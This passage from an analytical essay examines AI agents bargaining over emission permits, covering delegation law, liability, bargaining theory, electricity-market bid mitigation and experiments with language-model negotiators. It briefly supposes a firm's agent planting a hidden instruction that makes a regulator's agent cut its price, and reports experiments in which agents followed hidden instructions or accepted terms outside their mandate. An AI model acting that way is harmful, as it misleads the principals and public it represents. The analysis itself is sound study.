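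Under another British rule, which is in tension with *Meroni*, a public body may adopt a policy but must remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. An agent that can never go beyond 35 units would satisfy a European court's wish for precise limits, but a British court might find that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider exceptions. Besides being a safety measure, escalation to a person may therefore be what makes the hard limit lawful in Britain.

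### The case for treating an agent as a tool

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the best-known argument for automation, the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American agencies could lawfully use machine learning even for some decisions that officials now make. Agencies have long relied on measuring instruments, and using a pollution monitor is not considered handing over the agency's power. Courts distrust delegation to private parties largely because those parties have interests of their own, which software lacks. And an agency must state its goal mathematically before an algorithm can pursue it, which arguably gives clearer guidance than many statutes give officials.

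That last point fits the systems of 2017 better than an agent built on a language model. The supplier has already trained tendencies into the model before the agency adds its instructions in ordinary prose, so the agency has not specified everything the model will pursue. The comparison with instruments is also strained, because a pollution monitor measures a quantity, while a bargaining agent chooses between $1,400 and $1,650 on the public's behalf. A narrow mandate weakens this objection, but it also leaves the agent with less to negotiate.

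Danielle Citron pointed out in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers can change a policy when they translate it into code, without anyone having debated the change. She described a benefits system in Colorado where programmers had put in hundreds of incorrect rules. Ryan Calo and Citron later argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures and courts trust agencies with broad powers because officials have expertise and judgment. They concluded that an agency undermines its claim to those powers when it automates the judgment away.

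An Australian tax case shows how the objection could hurt a firm. In *Pintarich* (2018), a tax officer used a computer template to produce a letter saying that a lump sum would settle a taxpayer's debt, including the interest. He paid, but the tax office then said he still owed interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so in their view no decision had been made. The third judge thought the law should keep up with automation, and the ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. But if other courts followed the majority, they could find that an agency had never decided to sell a plant the 30 units it had paid for.

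Regulators seem cautious. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, looks at how AI could change financial services and the regulator's own work. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the FCA could let its agents exchange information with firms' agents and sort what firms submit. Human supervisors would stay responsible for the key decisions, and AI would not be given so much autonomy that people merely observe. Under this arrangement, agents would handle much of the communication between a regulator and a firm but would not make concessions.

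### Reasons, notice and challenge

Even a lawful delegation leaves the agency with duties to the people who live with the result. They vary considerably between the three systems.

| | Giving reasons | Telling the public first | Challenging the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The Administrative Procedure Act requires brief grounds for most refusals. Courts can strike down arbitrary action and judge it by the reasons given at the time | The Act requires notice and a chance to comment before most binding rules | Anyone whom final agency action adversely affects can generally sue |
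| European Union bodies | The treaties require reasons for legal acts | No general equivalent of the American procedure, though many individual laws require consultation | A person to whom the decision is not addressed usually has to show direct and individual concern, which is difficult for neighbours |
| United Kingdom | No general duty, but statutes often impose one and courts do so where fairness requires it | No general duty, but many statutes require consultation | Anyone with a sufficient interest can seek judicial review, in England and Wales promptly and within three months |

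Giving reasons is, in principle, the easiest of these duties for software to meet. The agent's record could include the harm estimate, the wind forecast, the offers and the limit that applied. But a language model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it arrived at its offer. A court that judges an agency by its actual reasons would therefore find the record more useful than the model's explanation.

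Public notice is much harder to fit into half an hour. Under the US Clean Air Act, a significant change to a large plant's operating permit normally needs at least 30 days of public comment. But officials can approve trading provisions and alternative ways of operating in advance and include them in the permit. So an agency could consult the public once on the range of possible deals and let its agent choose within that range. The agency may have to consult the public anyway if the agent's mandate has hard limits. Agencies can issue loose policy statements without consultation, but a limit that software can't depart from looks like a binding rule.

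However, if the agency publishes its $40 minimum for consultation, the plant will know exactly how little it can offer. The agency could instead publish a minimum of $55 a unit, which would bring in $1,650 for 30 units but rule out worthwhile deals with plants that gain only $50 a unit. If it published the $40 minimum but kept its target secret, residents would not know how hard their agent was bargaining.

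The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 governs one kind of negotiation between an agency and the industry it regulates. It lets the agency convene a committee of affected interests, normally of no more than 25 people, to agree on the text of a proposed rule. The agency announces the committee publicly, and people who think it leaves them out can apply to join. If the committee agrees, the agency still publishes the proposal for comment and may change it. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), student-loan companies complained that the agency had broken an official's promise to follow the committee's consensus. The appeals court refused to enforce such a promise, which it thought would surrender the agency's authority to the industry.

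The Act covers the drafting of general rules over months, so it gives no authority for a half-hour deal with one plant. It does show that Congress, in exchange for letting regulators bargain, wanted committee seats for everyone significantly affected and a public check afterwards. A deal between two agents over extra emissions provides neither. The committee model would be much better suited to the earlier stage when plants, residents and officials could argue about what the mandate should contain.

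A right to challenge the deal is also much less useful when the deal ends before anyone hears of it. By the time a resident has found a lawyer, the plant will have emitted the 30 units. American courts can sometimes hear a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a ruling. But a judgment months later won't undo the pollution, and residents would probably do better to challenge the mandate itself. They may also be able to sue the plant, since the Clean Air Act lets citizens enforce emission limits in court. The agency's consent might not protect the plant if the permit made no provision for the deal.

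### Whether the deal binds the firm

An AI agent can probably bind the firm that uses it to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. Under a federal statute of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because electronic agents made it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the party being bound.

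A Singapore case shows how much a firm can lose this way. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to cancel them, and that the buyers' mistake did not undo the contracts. The majority judged whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake by what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not foreseen the error. That test suits software that always gives the same output for the same input, but it is much less clear whose knowledge counts when a language model generates its offers during the negotiation.

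American law treats the two sides of the example differently if an agent exceeds its authority. A firm can be bound by an agent that merely appears to have authority, if the firm created that appearance. A plant whose agent agrees to pay $1,900 despite a secret ceiling of $1,700 may therefore have to pay it. The federal government is not bound by apparent authority. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), farmers in Idaho insured a wheat crop after the government's local representatives accepted it, then lost most of it to drought. Regulations unknown to the farmers excluded the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover. On the same reasoning, a plant that bought 45 units from a federal agency's agent authorized to sell only 35 might have broken its permit. Plants therefore have good reason to insist that the agency publish the cap.

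### Why regulators hold the firm responsible

Who answers for breaking the law is a separate question from whether a contract exists. In March 2026 the UK's DRCF wrote in a foresight paper that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law, though it cautioned that the paper does not indicate policy. The CMA's guidance of the same month is more direct. A business answers for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*. The CMA can fine businesses up to 10% of their annual global turnover for breaking consumer law.

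On 30 October the DRCF's regulators issued *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement about personal agents that act for consumers. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes their position that autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The statement also asks businesses to consider how people give an agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer rules apply to personal agents as to any other product. The FCA says responsibility in regulated financial firms rests with the firm and its senior managers.

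The case for this position is mostly practical. The firm chooses the agent, writes its mandate and keeps the profit, and the software has no money to pay a fine. If autonomy were a defence, a firm could escape a rule by automating the work that the rule covers. Air Canada tried something close to that defence in 2024, after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. A Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling was on a small claim and set no binding precedent, though a higher court would be unlikely to decide differently.

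Critics accept that the firm should answer to outsiders for its agent's actions, but worry about how it will trace faults and recover losses. The DRCF concedes that errors can cascade between agents until it is hard to establish who caused them. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq finds that the March paper covers risks well but offers few remedies, and argues that contracts now need to cover cases where an agent departs from the firm's instructions. Suppliers have started to put that risk on their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A plant whose supplier used such terms would pay for its agent's violations and have little chance of recovering the money. The article also describes a bill, announced by two US senators on 1 October, that would expose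 both the builders and the users of agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

The British statements mainly concern firms dealing with consumers, and none covers a regulator whose own agent makes a bad deal. Fining a public body would probably achieve little, since taxpayers would pay the fine. An agency's equivalent of the senior manager would be a named official who signs the agent's mandate and has to defend the deals made under it.

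### What the courts have not settled

No court in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have ruled on a deal that a regulator's agent negotiated with a firm's agent. The existing cases concern contracts involving simpler software and powers delegated to people and organisations. Judges would have to decide whether to treat a concession inside a published range as the agency's own decision, or to follow the Australian majority and look for a human mind behind it.

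Courts would face a harder question if one agent manipulated the other. Suppose the plant's agent hides an instruction in a document, and the regulator's agent reads it and drops its price to $1,200. If a person at the plant had planned this, ordinary fraud law would probably be enough. If the agent had come up with it alone, a court would have to decide whether the plant can keep a bargain that nobody there knew was dishonest. Making the plant pay any fine would not settle whether its permission to emit was valid.

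Regulators may publish guidance before courts rule on these questions. The ICO's William Malcolm, in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), acknowledges that agents raise "some novel questions about how the law applies" and promises guidance in spring 2027. The FCA plans a framework for agents in finance covering identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Both concern agents that act for consumers or firms, so a regulator that wanted its own agent to bargain would still need its legislature or a court to settle how the law applies.

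## Hidden costs and false reports

Until now, both agents have known that the plant gains 100x − x² dollars from emitting x extra units. In reality, only the plant would know this, because its profit depends on its fuel contracts, the state of its turbines and what it has promised its customers.

Suppose the plant's agent claims a gain of only 80x − x². The harm is still $40 a unit, so the efficient quantity appears to be 20 units. At that quantity, the claimed gain is $1,200 and the harm is $800, so an equal split gives a payment of $1,000. But the plant's true gain from 20 units is $1,600, so it keeps $600 after the payment, compared with $450 if it had been honest. The public's gain falls from $450 to $200. Their combined gain is $800 instead of $900, because the plant gave up ten units with a net value of $100 to be consistent with its false claim.

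This is the most profitable lie of its kind, because a plant that claims even less also gets fewer units. A lie about fixed costs can be more profitable. If the plant reports its true formula but invents a $600 start-up cost, it still gets 30 units and pays less for them.

| Plant's claim | Units | Payment | Plant's true gain | Public's gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x − x² (the truth) | 30 | $1,650 | $450 | $450 | $0 |
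| 80x − x² | 20 | $1,000 | $600 | $200 | $100 |
| 60x − x² | 10 | $450 | $450 | $50 | $400 |
| 100x − x², minus an invented $600 | 30 | $1,350 | $750 | $150 | $0 |

The regulator's agent could also overstate the harm. If each side chooses its best exaggeration given the other's, the plant claims 85x − x² and the agency claims harm of $55 a unit. They agree on 15 units for $937.50, each gains $337.50, and a quarter of the surplus is lost. An agency that has to publish its harm estimate cannot do this, which protects the surplus but means that only the plant can lie.

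### Why better bargaining rules don't solve it

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, there is no protocol in which honesty is always each side's best strategy and no good deal is lost. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one item. Each side knows what the item is worth to them but knows only the odds for the other side's value, and neither value gives any clue to the other. The ranges of possible values overlap, so either side may value the item more. Both sides are free to refuse a deal from which they expect to lose, and nobody else puts in money. Under these conditions, no set of rules can ensure that the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

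Making both sides honest would require two different prices. The plant has no reason to lie if it pays an amount equal to the harm it does, because its own report then has no effect on the price. The agency has no reason to lie if it receives what the permission is worth to the plant. In the example, the plant would pay $1,200 and the agency would receive $2,100, so someone else would have to contribute the other $900. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every fully efficient scheme runs short of money on average if both sides are free to refuse.

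The loss may be modest. Suppose a plant wants a single block of permission, and the block's value to the plant and the harm it would cause are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000. Under the best possible rules, the two sides complete a deal only if the value exceeds the harm by at least $250. They complete only 56% of the worthwhile deals, but because those are the ones with the largest gains, they capture 84% of the possible gain.

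The theorem holds however long the talks take and whatever they cost, so this loss would remain even if Krier's agents made bargaining almost free. A regulator can avoid the loss in other ways by changing the conditions. For example, if it publishes a reliable harm estimate, only the plant has a secret. The agency can then charge $40 a unit and let the plant choose how many to buy. The plant buys 30 units, which is efficient, but it keeps the entire $900.

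The agency could recover some of that for the public by selling access in advance. In January, a plant doesn't know how profitable a half-hour in August will be. It might pay an annual fee for the right to buy extra units at $40 each, and it couldn't back out of the fee if August turned out to be disappointing. The fee has to be low enough for plants with poor prospects to join, so this works best when plants expect roughly similar years.

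### Menus

Without an advance fee, an agency that wants a share of the gain has to charge more than the cost of the harm, and it doesn't know how much the plant can afford. In 1982, David Baron and Roger Myerson solved a version of this problem for a regulator facing a monopoly with unknown costs. Their regulator offers a menu of contracts designed so that each type of firm prefers the one intended for it.

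Suppose the plant is equally likely to be strong, with a gain of 100x − x², or weak, with a gain of 80x − x². If the agency could tell which it was, it could charge a strong plant $2,100 for 30 units and a weak one $1,200 for 20. But if it offers both deals, a strong plant will take the weak plant's deal and keep $400. The strong plant will choose 30 units only if that deal also leaves it at least $400, so the agency has to cut the price to $1,700.

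The agency can do better by making the small deal less attractive. If the small deal is 10 units for $700, a strong plant that takes it keeps only $200, so the agency can charge $1,900 for 30 units. (The strong plant is then indifferent between the two, and a discount of a dollar would settle it.)

| Offers | Strong plant takes | Weak plant takes | Public's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency knows the plant's type | 30 units for $2,100 | 20 units for $1,200 | $650 |
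| Menu with efficient quantities | 30 units for $1,700 | 20 units for $1,200 | $450 |
| Best menu for the public | 30 units for $1,900 | 10 units for $700 | $500 |

The agency's best menu gives a weak plant 10 units when 20 would be efficient, which loses $100 of surplus. The agency accepts this loss because giving weak plants less lets it earn more from strong ones. Baron and Myerson's regulator similarly holds output below the efficient level for every firm except the one with the lowest possible costs. The less the regulator values the firm's profit, the larger this distortion. If it valued a dollar of profit as highly as a dollar for the public, it would return to a price of $40 a unit.

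If the plant's profit is the only secret and the agency can commit to its offers, a bargaining agent cannot get the agency a better result than the best menu of prices. This follows from the revelation principle, a general result in economics. In any negotiation, each type of plant ends up with some outcome after telling its most profitable lies. The agency could put those outcomes on a menu instead, and each type would pick its own.

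One weakness of menus in practice is that the agency has to know what share of plants are strong. If at least two-thirds are, its best menu has a single option, 30 units for $2,100, which excludes weak plants. An agency that wrongly believes the share is that high will therefore miss deals with weak plants that it should have made.

The agency also has to stick to the menu. Once a plant has chosen 10 units for $700, it has apparently shown that it is weak, and both sides would then gain from trading another 10. If they split that gain equally, the plant pays $450 for those units. A strong plant that saw this coming would pretend to be weak, collect 20 units for $1,150 and keep $450, instead of the $200 it gets from the deal meant for it. Agents that can reopen a deal in seconds strengthen this temptation. A mandate could remove the temptation by allowing one deal per plant in each half-hour.

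### The ratchet effect

The same problem arises when deals are repeated. If a plant shows in one deal that it can pay $1,900, the regulator's agent will ask for $2,100 in the next. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the classic example, Soviet planners raised the target for any factory that beat it, so managers learned to hold output back.

Suppose the example has one more half-hour of trading, in which the agency uses what it has learned from the plant's first choice. A strong plant that chooses 30 units for $1,900 keeps $200 now and nothing later. If it chooses 10 units for $700, it still keeps $200 now, but the agency takes it for a weak plant and next offers it 20 units for $1,200, which lets the plant keep another $400. To get the strong plant to choose honestly at the start, the agency would have to let it keep $600 right away by selling it the 30 units for $1,500.

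With two later half-hours, the price would have to drop to $1,100, which is less than the harm. The agency might accept one loss to earn $900 on each later deal. But at $1,100, a weak plant would also buy the 30 units, keep $400 and then refuse the tougher terms that followed. Agents that trade every half-hour would therefore face a much stronger ratchet than officials who renegotiate a permit every five years.

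The usual remedy is to fix the terms for a long period. British regulators, for instance, set price controls for energy and water networks several years at a time, so a company that cuts its costs keeps part of the savings until the next review. A regulator's agent could offer the same menu all year and have no access to a plant's earlier choices. The agency would lose some money by ignoring what it could learn from those choices, and would find it harder to notice a plant whose claims are inconsistent.

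### How electricity markets test a bid

Operators of electricity markets in the United States have dealt with hidden costs for more than 25 years. They pay generators based on their bids, and a firm with little competition can bid far above its costs. New York's operator, NYISO, introduced automated mitigation of such bids in 1999. Others followed after the California crisis of 2000, when manipulation raised prices by as much as 500%. Six American operators now use automated mitigation. They apply rules approved by a regulator, usually the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), but aren't regulators themselves.

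The procedure in New England has three steps. The first is a structural test of whether the market can do without a particular firm. The operator takes all the supply on offer, subtracts the firm's share and divides the rest by demand plus reserves. Suppose generators offer 20,000 megawatts, one firm controls 3,000 of them, and the region needs 17,500 for demand and reserves. The result is 17,000 divided by 17,500, or 0.97. A result below 1 means the region needs the firm, so the software then examines its bids.

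Suppose one of the firm's plants bids $155 a megawatt-hour. The conduct test compares this bid with the plant's reference level, the operator's estimate of what the plant would bid under real competition. A bid fails if it exceeds the reference level by more than $100 or 300%, whichever is lower. With a reference level of $40, the ceiling is $140, so the bid fails.

In the impact test, the software runs the market again with the plant's bid set at $40. *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks* (2026) expresses the test as a formula in which the bid fails if the original price is three times the new one, or $100 higher. If the price falls from $155 to $45, the limit is $135 (three times $45), so the bid fails again. The software replaces the bid with $40, and the plant earns the market price of $45.

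A bid of $140 would have passed and could have set the price for everyone, but a bid of $141 risks being cut to $40. A firm that knows its reference level therefore has a strong reason to bid just below the ceiling, but much less reason to bid any lower.

Outside its congested areas, NYISO uses the same margin of $100 or 300%, and it doesn't treat bids under $25 as excessive. Its tariff also bars it from applying automated mitigation where this would raise the average day-ahead price over the whole day. In congested areas, where a full power line shuts out competitors, the permitted margin shrinks as congestion becomes more frequent. It equals 2% of the average price, multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year and divided by the number of congested hours. In the area around the state capital, which had 187 congested hours in 2018 and an average price of $37.98, the margin comes to $35.58. If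 congestion were ten times as frequent, it would be $3.56. The rule therefore limits the effect on prices over the year as well as each bid, since a firm that used its full margin in every congested hour would raise the year's average price by about 2%.

California's procedure is simpler. If a power line is full, software at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) checks whether the supply beyond it would be adequate without the capacity that the three largest suppliers could withhold. If it wouldn't be, the software lowers bids there to the plant's default energy bid (California's term for a reference level) or to the system price, whichever is higher. According to the CAISO market monitors' *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), the software lowered only 28% of the day-ahead bids subject to mitigation, measured by capacity, and 19% of those in the 15-minute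 market.

The monitors conclude that most of these firms were already bidding competitively. They estimate that day-ahead prices were about 12% higher than they would have been under full competition. For that estimate, they take each plant's cost to be the lower of its default energy bid and its actual bid. If the default bids are too high, the software will miss some excessive bids and the monitors will underestimate the markup.

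### Who decides what a plant's costs are

Operators mainly set reference levels by averaging a plant's past accepted offers, adding up its estimated costs, or using past market prices at its location. Adelowo and Bohland (2022) point out that estimating costs precisely requires information that only the firm has, and that firms have an incentive to overstate their costs. Operators therefore rely on past offers, although firms choose those as well.

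Shawhan, Messer and colleagues tested this weakness in the laboratory in *An experimental test of automatic mitigation of wholesale electricity prices* (2011). Participants played power plant owners, and the software compared their offers with an average of their recent accepted offers from periods without congestion. The procedure kept prices close to cost when owners had little market power in those periods, but when they had a lot, they gradually raised prices well above cost.

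Every low bid tightens a plant's future limit. A plant that costs $40 to run and always bids $40 keeps its ceiling at $140. If it can get offers of $60 accepted in quiet periods, its reference level drifts up to $60 and its ceiling rises to $160. According to the headline of a summary on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, the experiment "Finds the Procedures Work", but this is true only where competition in the quiet periods is already healthy. An emissions regulator would be taking a risk by assuming such competition, since a town may have just one large plant in every period.

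California lets firms choose among several methods by ranking them for each plant, under CAISO's *Market Power Mitigation Procedures* (2026), in force since May. For a gas plant, the cost-based option adds 10% to the combined cost of fuel, carbon allowances and maintenance. The price-based option averages the lowest quarter of prices at the plant's location during the hours it ran in the past 90 days. Batteries have their own option, which allows for the profit they give up by discharging too early. An undated CAISO manual limits a firm to two ranking changes in any 365 days without special approval, which makes it harder to switch to whichever method is most generous that week.

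A firm can also negotiate its default energy bid by proposing a figure or formula with supporting documents. CAISO has to reply in writing within 10 business days. If it rejects the proposal, the two sides have to negotiate in good faith until 60 days after the submission. If they still disagree, the firm can take its proposal to FERC. Until then, the firm can use one of the other methods, or CAISO may set a temporary figure. CAISO must report every negotiated figure to FERC soon after the end of the month, and can reopen one that looks outdated or wrong.

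This is probably the closest working equivalent to a negotiation between a regulator's agent and a firm's. People spend up to two months bargaining over a number, with documents and a right of appeal, and software then applies it every few minutes without further bargaining. The rules specify which methods apply if talks fail, so a firm that already does well under one of them has little need to compromise. This suggests that officials could negotiate the plant's profit formula once a year and let the agents trade using it, although the firm would have the same reasons to distort the truth in the annual talks.

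Costs sometimes change too fast for this, for example when the price of gas jumps overnight, so California lets firms ask for a temporary increase. The software automatically accepts requests below a "reasonableness threshold", and CAISO can audit them afterwards. Above the threshold, the firm has to provide evidence of its higher costs before the change takes effect. CAISO reports few requests in 2025. Eight plants made manual requests over three days in January, and one plant made automated requests for its start-up or minimum running costs on 11 days. A regulator's agent could copy this two-stage design by accepting small changes without evidence and checking them later, but passing large ones to a person.

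### Do the tests change how firms bid?

Automated mitigation rarely replaces a bid in New England. This could mean that the threat of mitigation deters firms from bidding too high, or that the limits are so loose that firms can ignore them. *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025) uses hourly bids for each generator in New York and New England from 2019 to examine which explanation is right.

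They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Simply comparing hours with and without screening would be misleading, because screening switches on when supply is tight, and firms bid higher then anyway. A firm in New England with a supply ratio of 1.01 has almost exactly the same market power as one with 0.99, but the software examines only the second firm's bids. If firms fear mitigation, the highest bid for each generator should drop suddenly at the cutoff. The researchers also adjusted for each generator's reference level and the price of gas.

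The main estimates show a drop of about $1 a megawatt-hour across each market as a whole, too small to distinguish from zero. Individual firms varied much more. The paper's introduction reports that 30–40% of the bidders analysed responded significantly, typically by cutting their highest bids by $4–5 in New England and $9–10 in New York. The detailed results support that share only for New England, where 24 to 26 of 74 bidders responded in the main estimates, compared with 10 to 17 of 75 in New York.

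The New York figures need even more caution. At least a quarter of the bidders with a significant response there raised their bids when screening began, the opposite of deterrence. The researchers didn't know where the New York generators were, so they used a market-wide measure of congestion, and the estimated effect changed sign in some of their checks. The New England result, where most of the responding firms lowered their bids, is more convincing. Reference levels are confidential in both markets, so the researchers reconstructed them from past bids.

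Fusar Bassini and colleagues conclude that the thresholds are probably too lax, and that rare mitigation is not evidence that deterrence works. They think it unlikely that the markets had no abuse to deter, because other studies have found signs of market power when supply is short. Many firms may also be unable to tell when the software is examining them. The firms that responded in New England were about two and a half times the size of the typical firm in the sample, and large firms are probably better at predicting when they will be examined.

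Better software could change that. The paper cites an earlier simulation in which bidders who knew screening was active bid right up to the threshold. An autobidder that predicted screening accurately could do this for small firms as well as large ones, which might raise the average bid.

The researchers simulated the New England market for 8,493 hours of 2019 to see what tighter rules would do. Under the current rules, at least one firm failed the structural test in 16.3% of the hours and the conduct test in 9.7%, but no firm failed the impact test. The software would therefore not have replaced any bids, which matches the operator's records for the year.

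| Rules in the simulation | Hours with replaced bids | Average fall in price in those hours | Buyers' gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 0 | – | – |
| Impact limit cut to $50 or 150% | 5 | $23 | $1.7 million |
| Conduct limit cut to $50 or 150% | 15 | $39 | $9.6 million |
| No structural test, so all firms face the other two | 32 | $65 | $31.4 million |

Buyers would gain between $350,000 and $980,000 for each hour of mitigation. Tighter rules would have intervened in at most 32 hours of the year, all in November and December, when an unusual amount of capacity was out of service. But the simulated firms bid exactly as the real ones had under the old rules. Real firms would adapt, and the researchers acknowledge that the results would then differ. Most of the buyers' gain would also come out of the sellers' revenue, so that part isn't a net gain to society.

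Sellers may object that lower limits would discourage investment in new plants. In a laboratory experiment, Kiesling and Wilson (2007), *An experimental analysis of the effects of automated mitigation procedures on investment*, found no effect of automated mitigation on overall investment in capacity. This result may not carry over to real markets, because the participants didn't have to finance a power station.

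The tests examine only the price in a bid, so they don't catch a firm that keeps a plant switched off by pretending it has broken down. They also weren't designed to catch rivals who raise their bids together.

### False measurements

A menu can make it profitable for a plant to be honest about its costs, but only if someone measures its emissions correctly. Suppose the plant buys 30 units and emits 33, but its monitor shows 30. The plant gains another $111, and the people downwind suffer another $120 of harm that nobody pays for. This can happen even if the agents negotiate perfectly.

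Large American power plants have continuous emission monitors, instruments in the chimney that sample the gas and record its contents throughout the day. The plant runs the monitor itself, so the EPA requires several checks. The operator has to test the instrument daily against gas of a known concentration, and at least once a year testers measure the same chimney with separate equipment. If readings are missing, the plant has to fill the gap with substitute figures that become less favourable to it as more data go missing. The plant is therefore unlikely to gain by switching the monitor off when emissions are high.

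Firms can also feed false data directly to a market's software. RTO Insider reports that FERC approved fines against Sonoran West Solar Holdings, a battery owner in California, for misleading figures on its batteries' starting charge. The software uses the starting charge to decide what a battery can deliver, and the market operator can't check it by comparing a bid with a reference level.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed official laboratory tests for years before researchers drove a few of them on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The EPA made the case public in September 2015. A regulator that relies on a plant's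 monitor should likewise measure the chimney's emissions with its own equipment, at times and under conditions that the plant's software cannot predict.

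## How language-model agents behave when they negotiate

Bargaining theory assumes that agents work out their best move. An agent built today would probably run on a language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and writes its offers and arguments in ordinary prose. Companies already use such agents for minor purchases. Walmart, for example, uses software from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of vendors.

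Researchers have also had language models negotiate with each other many thousands of times. The results suggest that a regulator's agent may be weaker than the firm's, reveal its limits, accept terms outside its mandate, or follow instructions hidden in the firm's messages. All four problems occurred in experiments with buyers and sellers. None of the experiments included a regulator, so it is an inference that a regulator's agent would fail in the same ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has run several of these experiments, wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that very little is known about how agents behave in complex real-world settings with many other agents.

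### How close they come to a good deal

The experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the one most like the power plant's negotiation. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played a buyer and a seller who had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew how strong the demand for its product was, just as only the plant knows its own profit. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations and compared them with the game's equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy against the other and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers.

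The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, which would be about $859 of the plant's $900. But they took three rounds on average, versus 1.25 in the equilibrium. If every round reduces the deal's value, as in Rubinstein's model, this delay wastes between 21% and 34% of the surplus. Liang and Xu present this range as a stress test. Software can exchange three offers in seconds, so the real loss should be much smaller unless the talks start just before the market interval closes.

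The best models also do well compared with people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a negotiation course at an American business school. In one case, an employer and a job candidate settle several terms at once, and both gain if each gives way on the terms that matter more to the other. On a normalized measure of their joint gain, 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874. GPT-5 averaged 0.960 when it negotiated with a copy of itself, but Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.754.

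Students also negotiated against models, over the price of a property in 89 completed sessions and over a job offer in 55. GPT-5 matched or beat the students, even though they had just finished the course and had received extra coaching before the job case. An agency's experienced lawyers might well do better than students.

### When one side has the better model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some agents run on a stronger model than others. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and received $100 to spend. Their agents then traded in a workplace chat channel without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its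 smallest model. The employees exchanged real goods based on one all-Opus run, in which the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, Opus and Haiku each sold the same 44 items once, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across all four runs, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12. These last two estimates of Opus's advantage could be too high, because the agents chose their own trades and Opus may have found better opportunities.

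The people whom Haiku represented didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

An agency would be even less likely to notice than the owner of the bike, who at least had some idea of its value. If an agency receives $1,300 for permitting an activity that does $1,200 of harm, it can't see that a better agent would have got $1,650.

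Participants' instructions made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and most of the advantage disappears after adjusting for that. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

Anthropic found the same pattern in September 2026 in *Project Swap*, a book exchange across six offices. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also told to try to make sure everyone went home with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the instructions did change how the agents behaved. But the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12 points. The score used Claude's own ranking of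 the books for each person, which matched that person's ranking on 61% of pairs (guessing would match on 50%). Opus's advantage may therefore have been smaller when measured by the books people actually wanted.

More specific instructions can matter a great deal. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink with delay, and those figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they divided the surplus. A principal could give its agent a false figure. For example, an agency in a hurry could tell its agent that delay would barely reduce the agency's gains. But both agents in the experiment took the figures as given, and a real plant might not believe the agency.

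The more capable model doesn't always win. When Liang and Xu had models negotiate with copies of themselves, buyers took 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship was highly capable, but when it sold to other companies' models it kept only 27% of the surplus, the worst result of any flagship. A regulator that sells emission permits needs to know how a model performs as a seller, and it would learn little about that from a general ranking of models.

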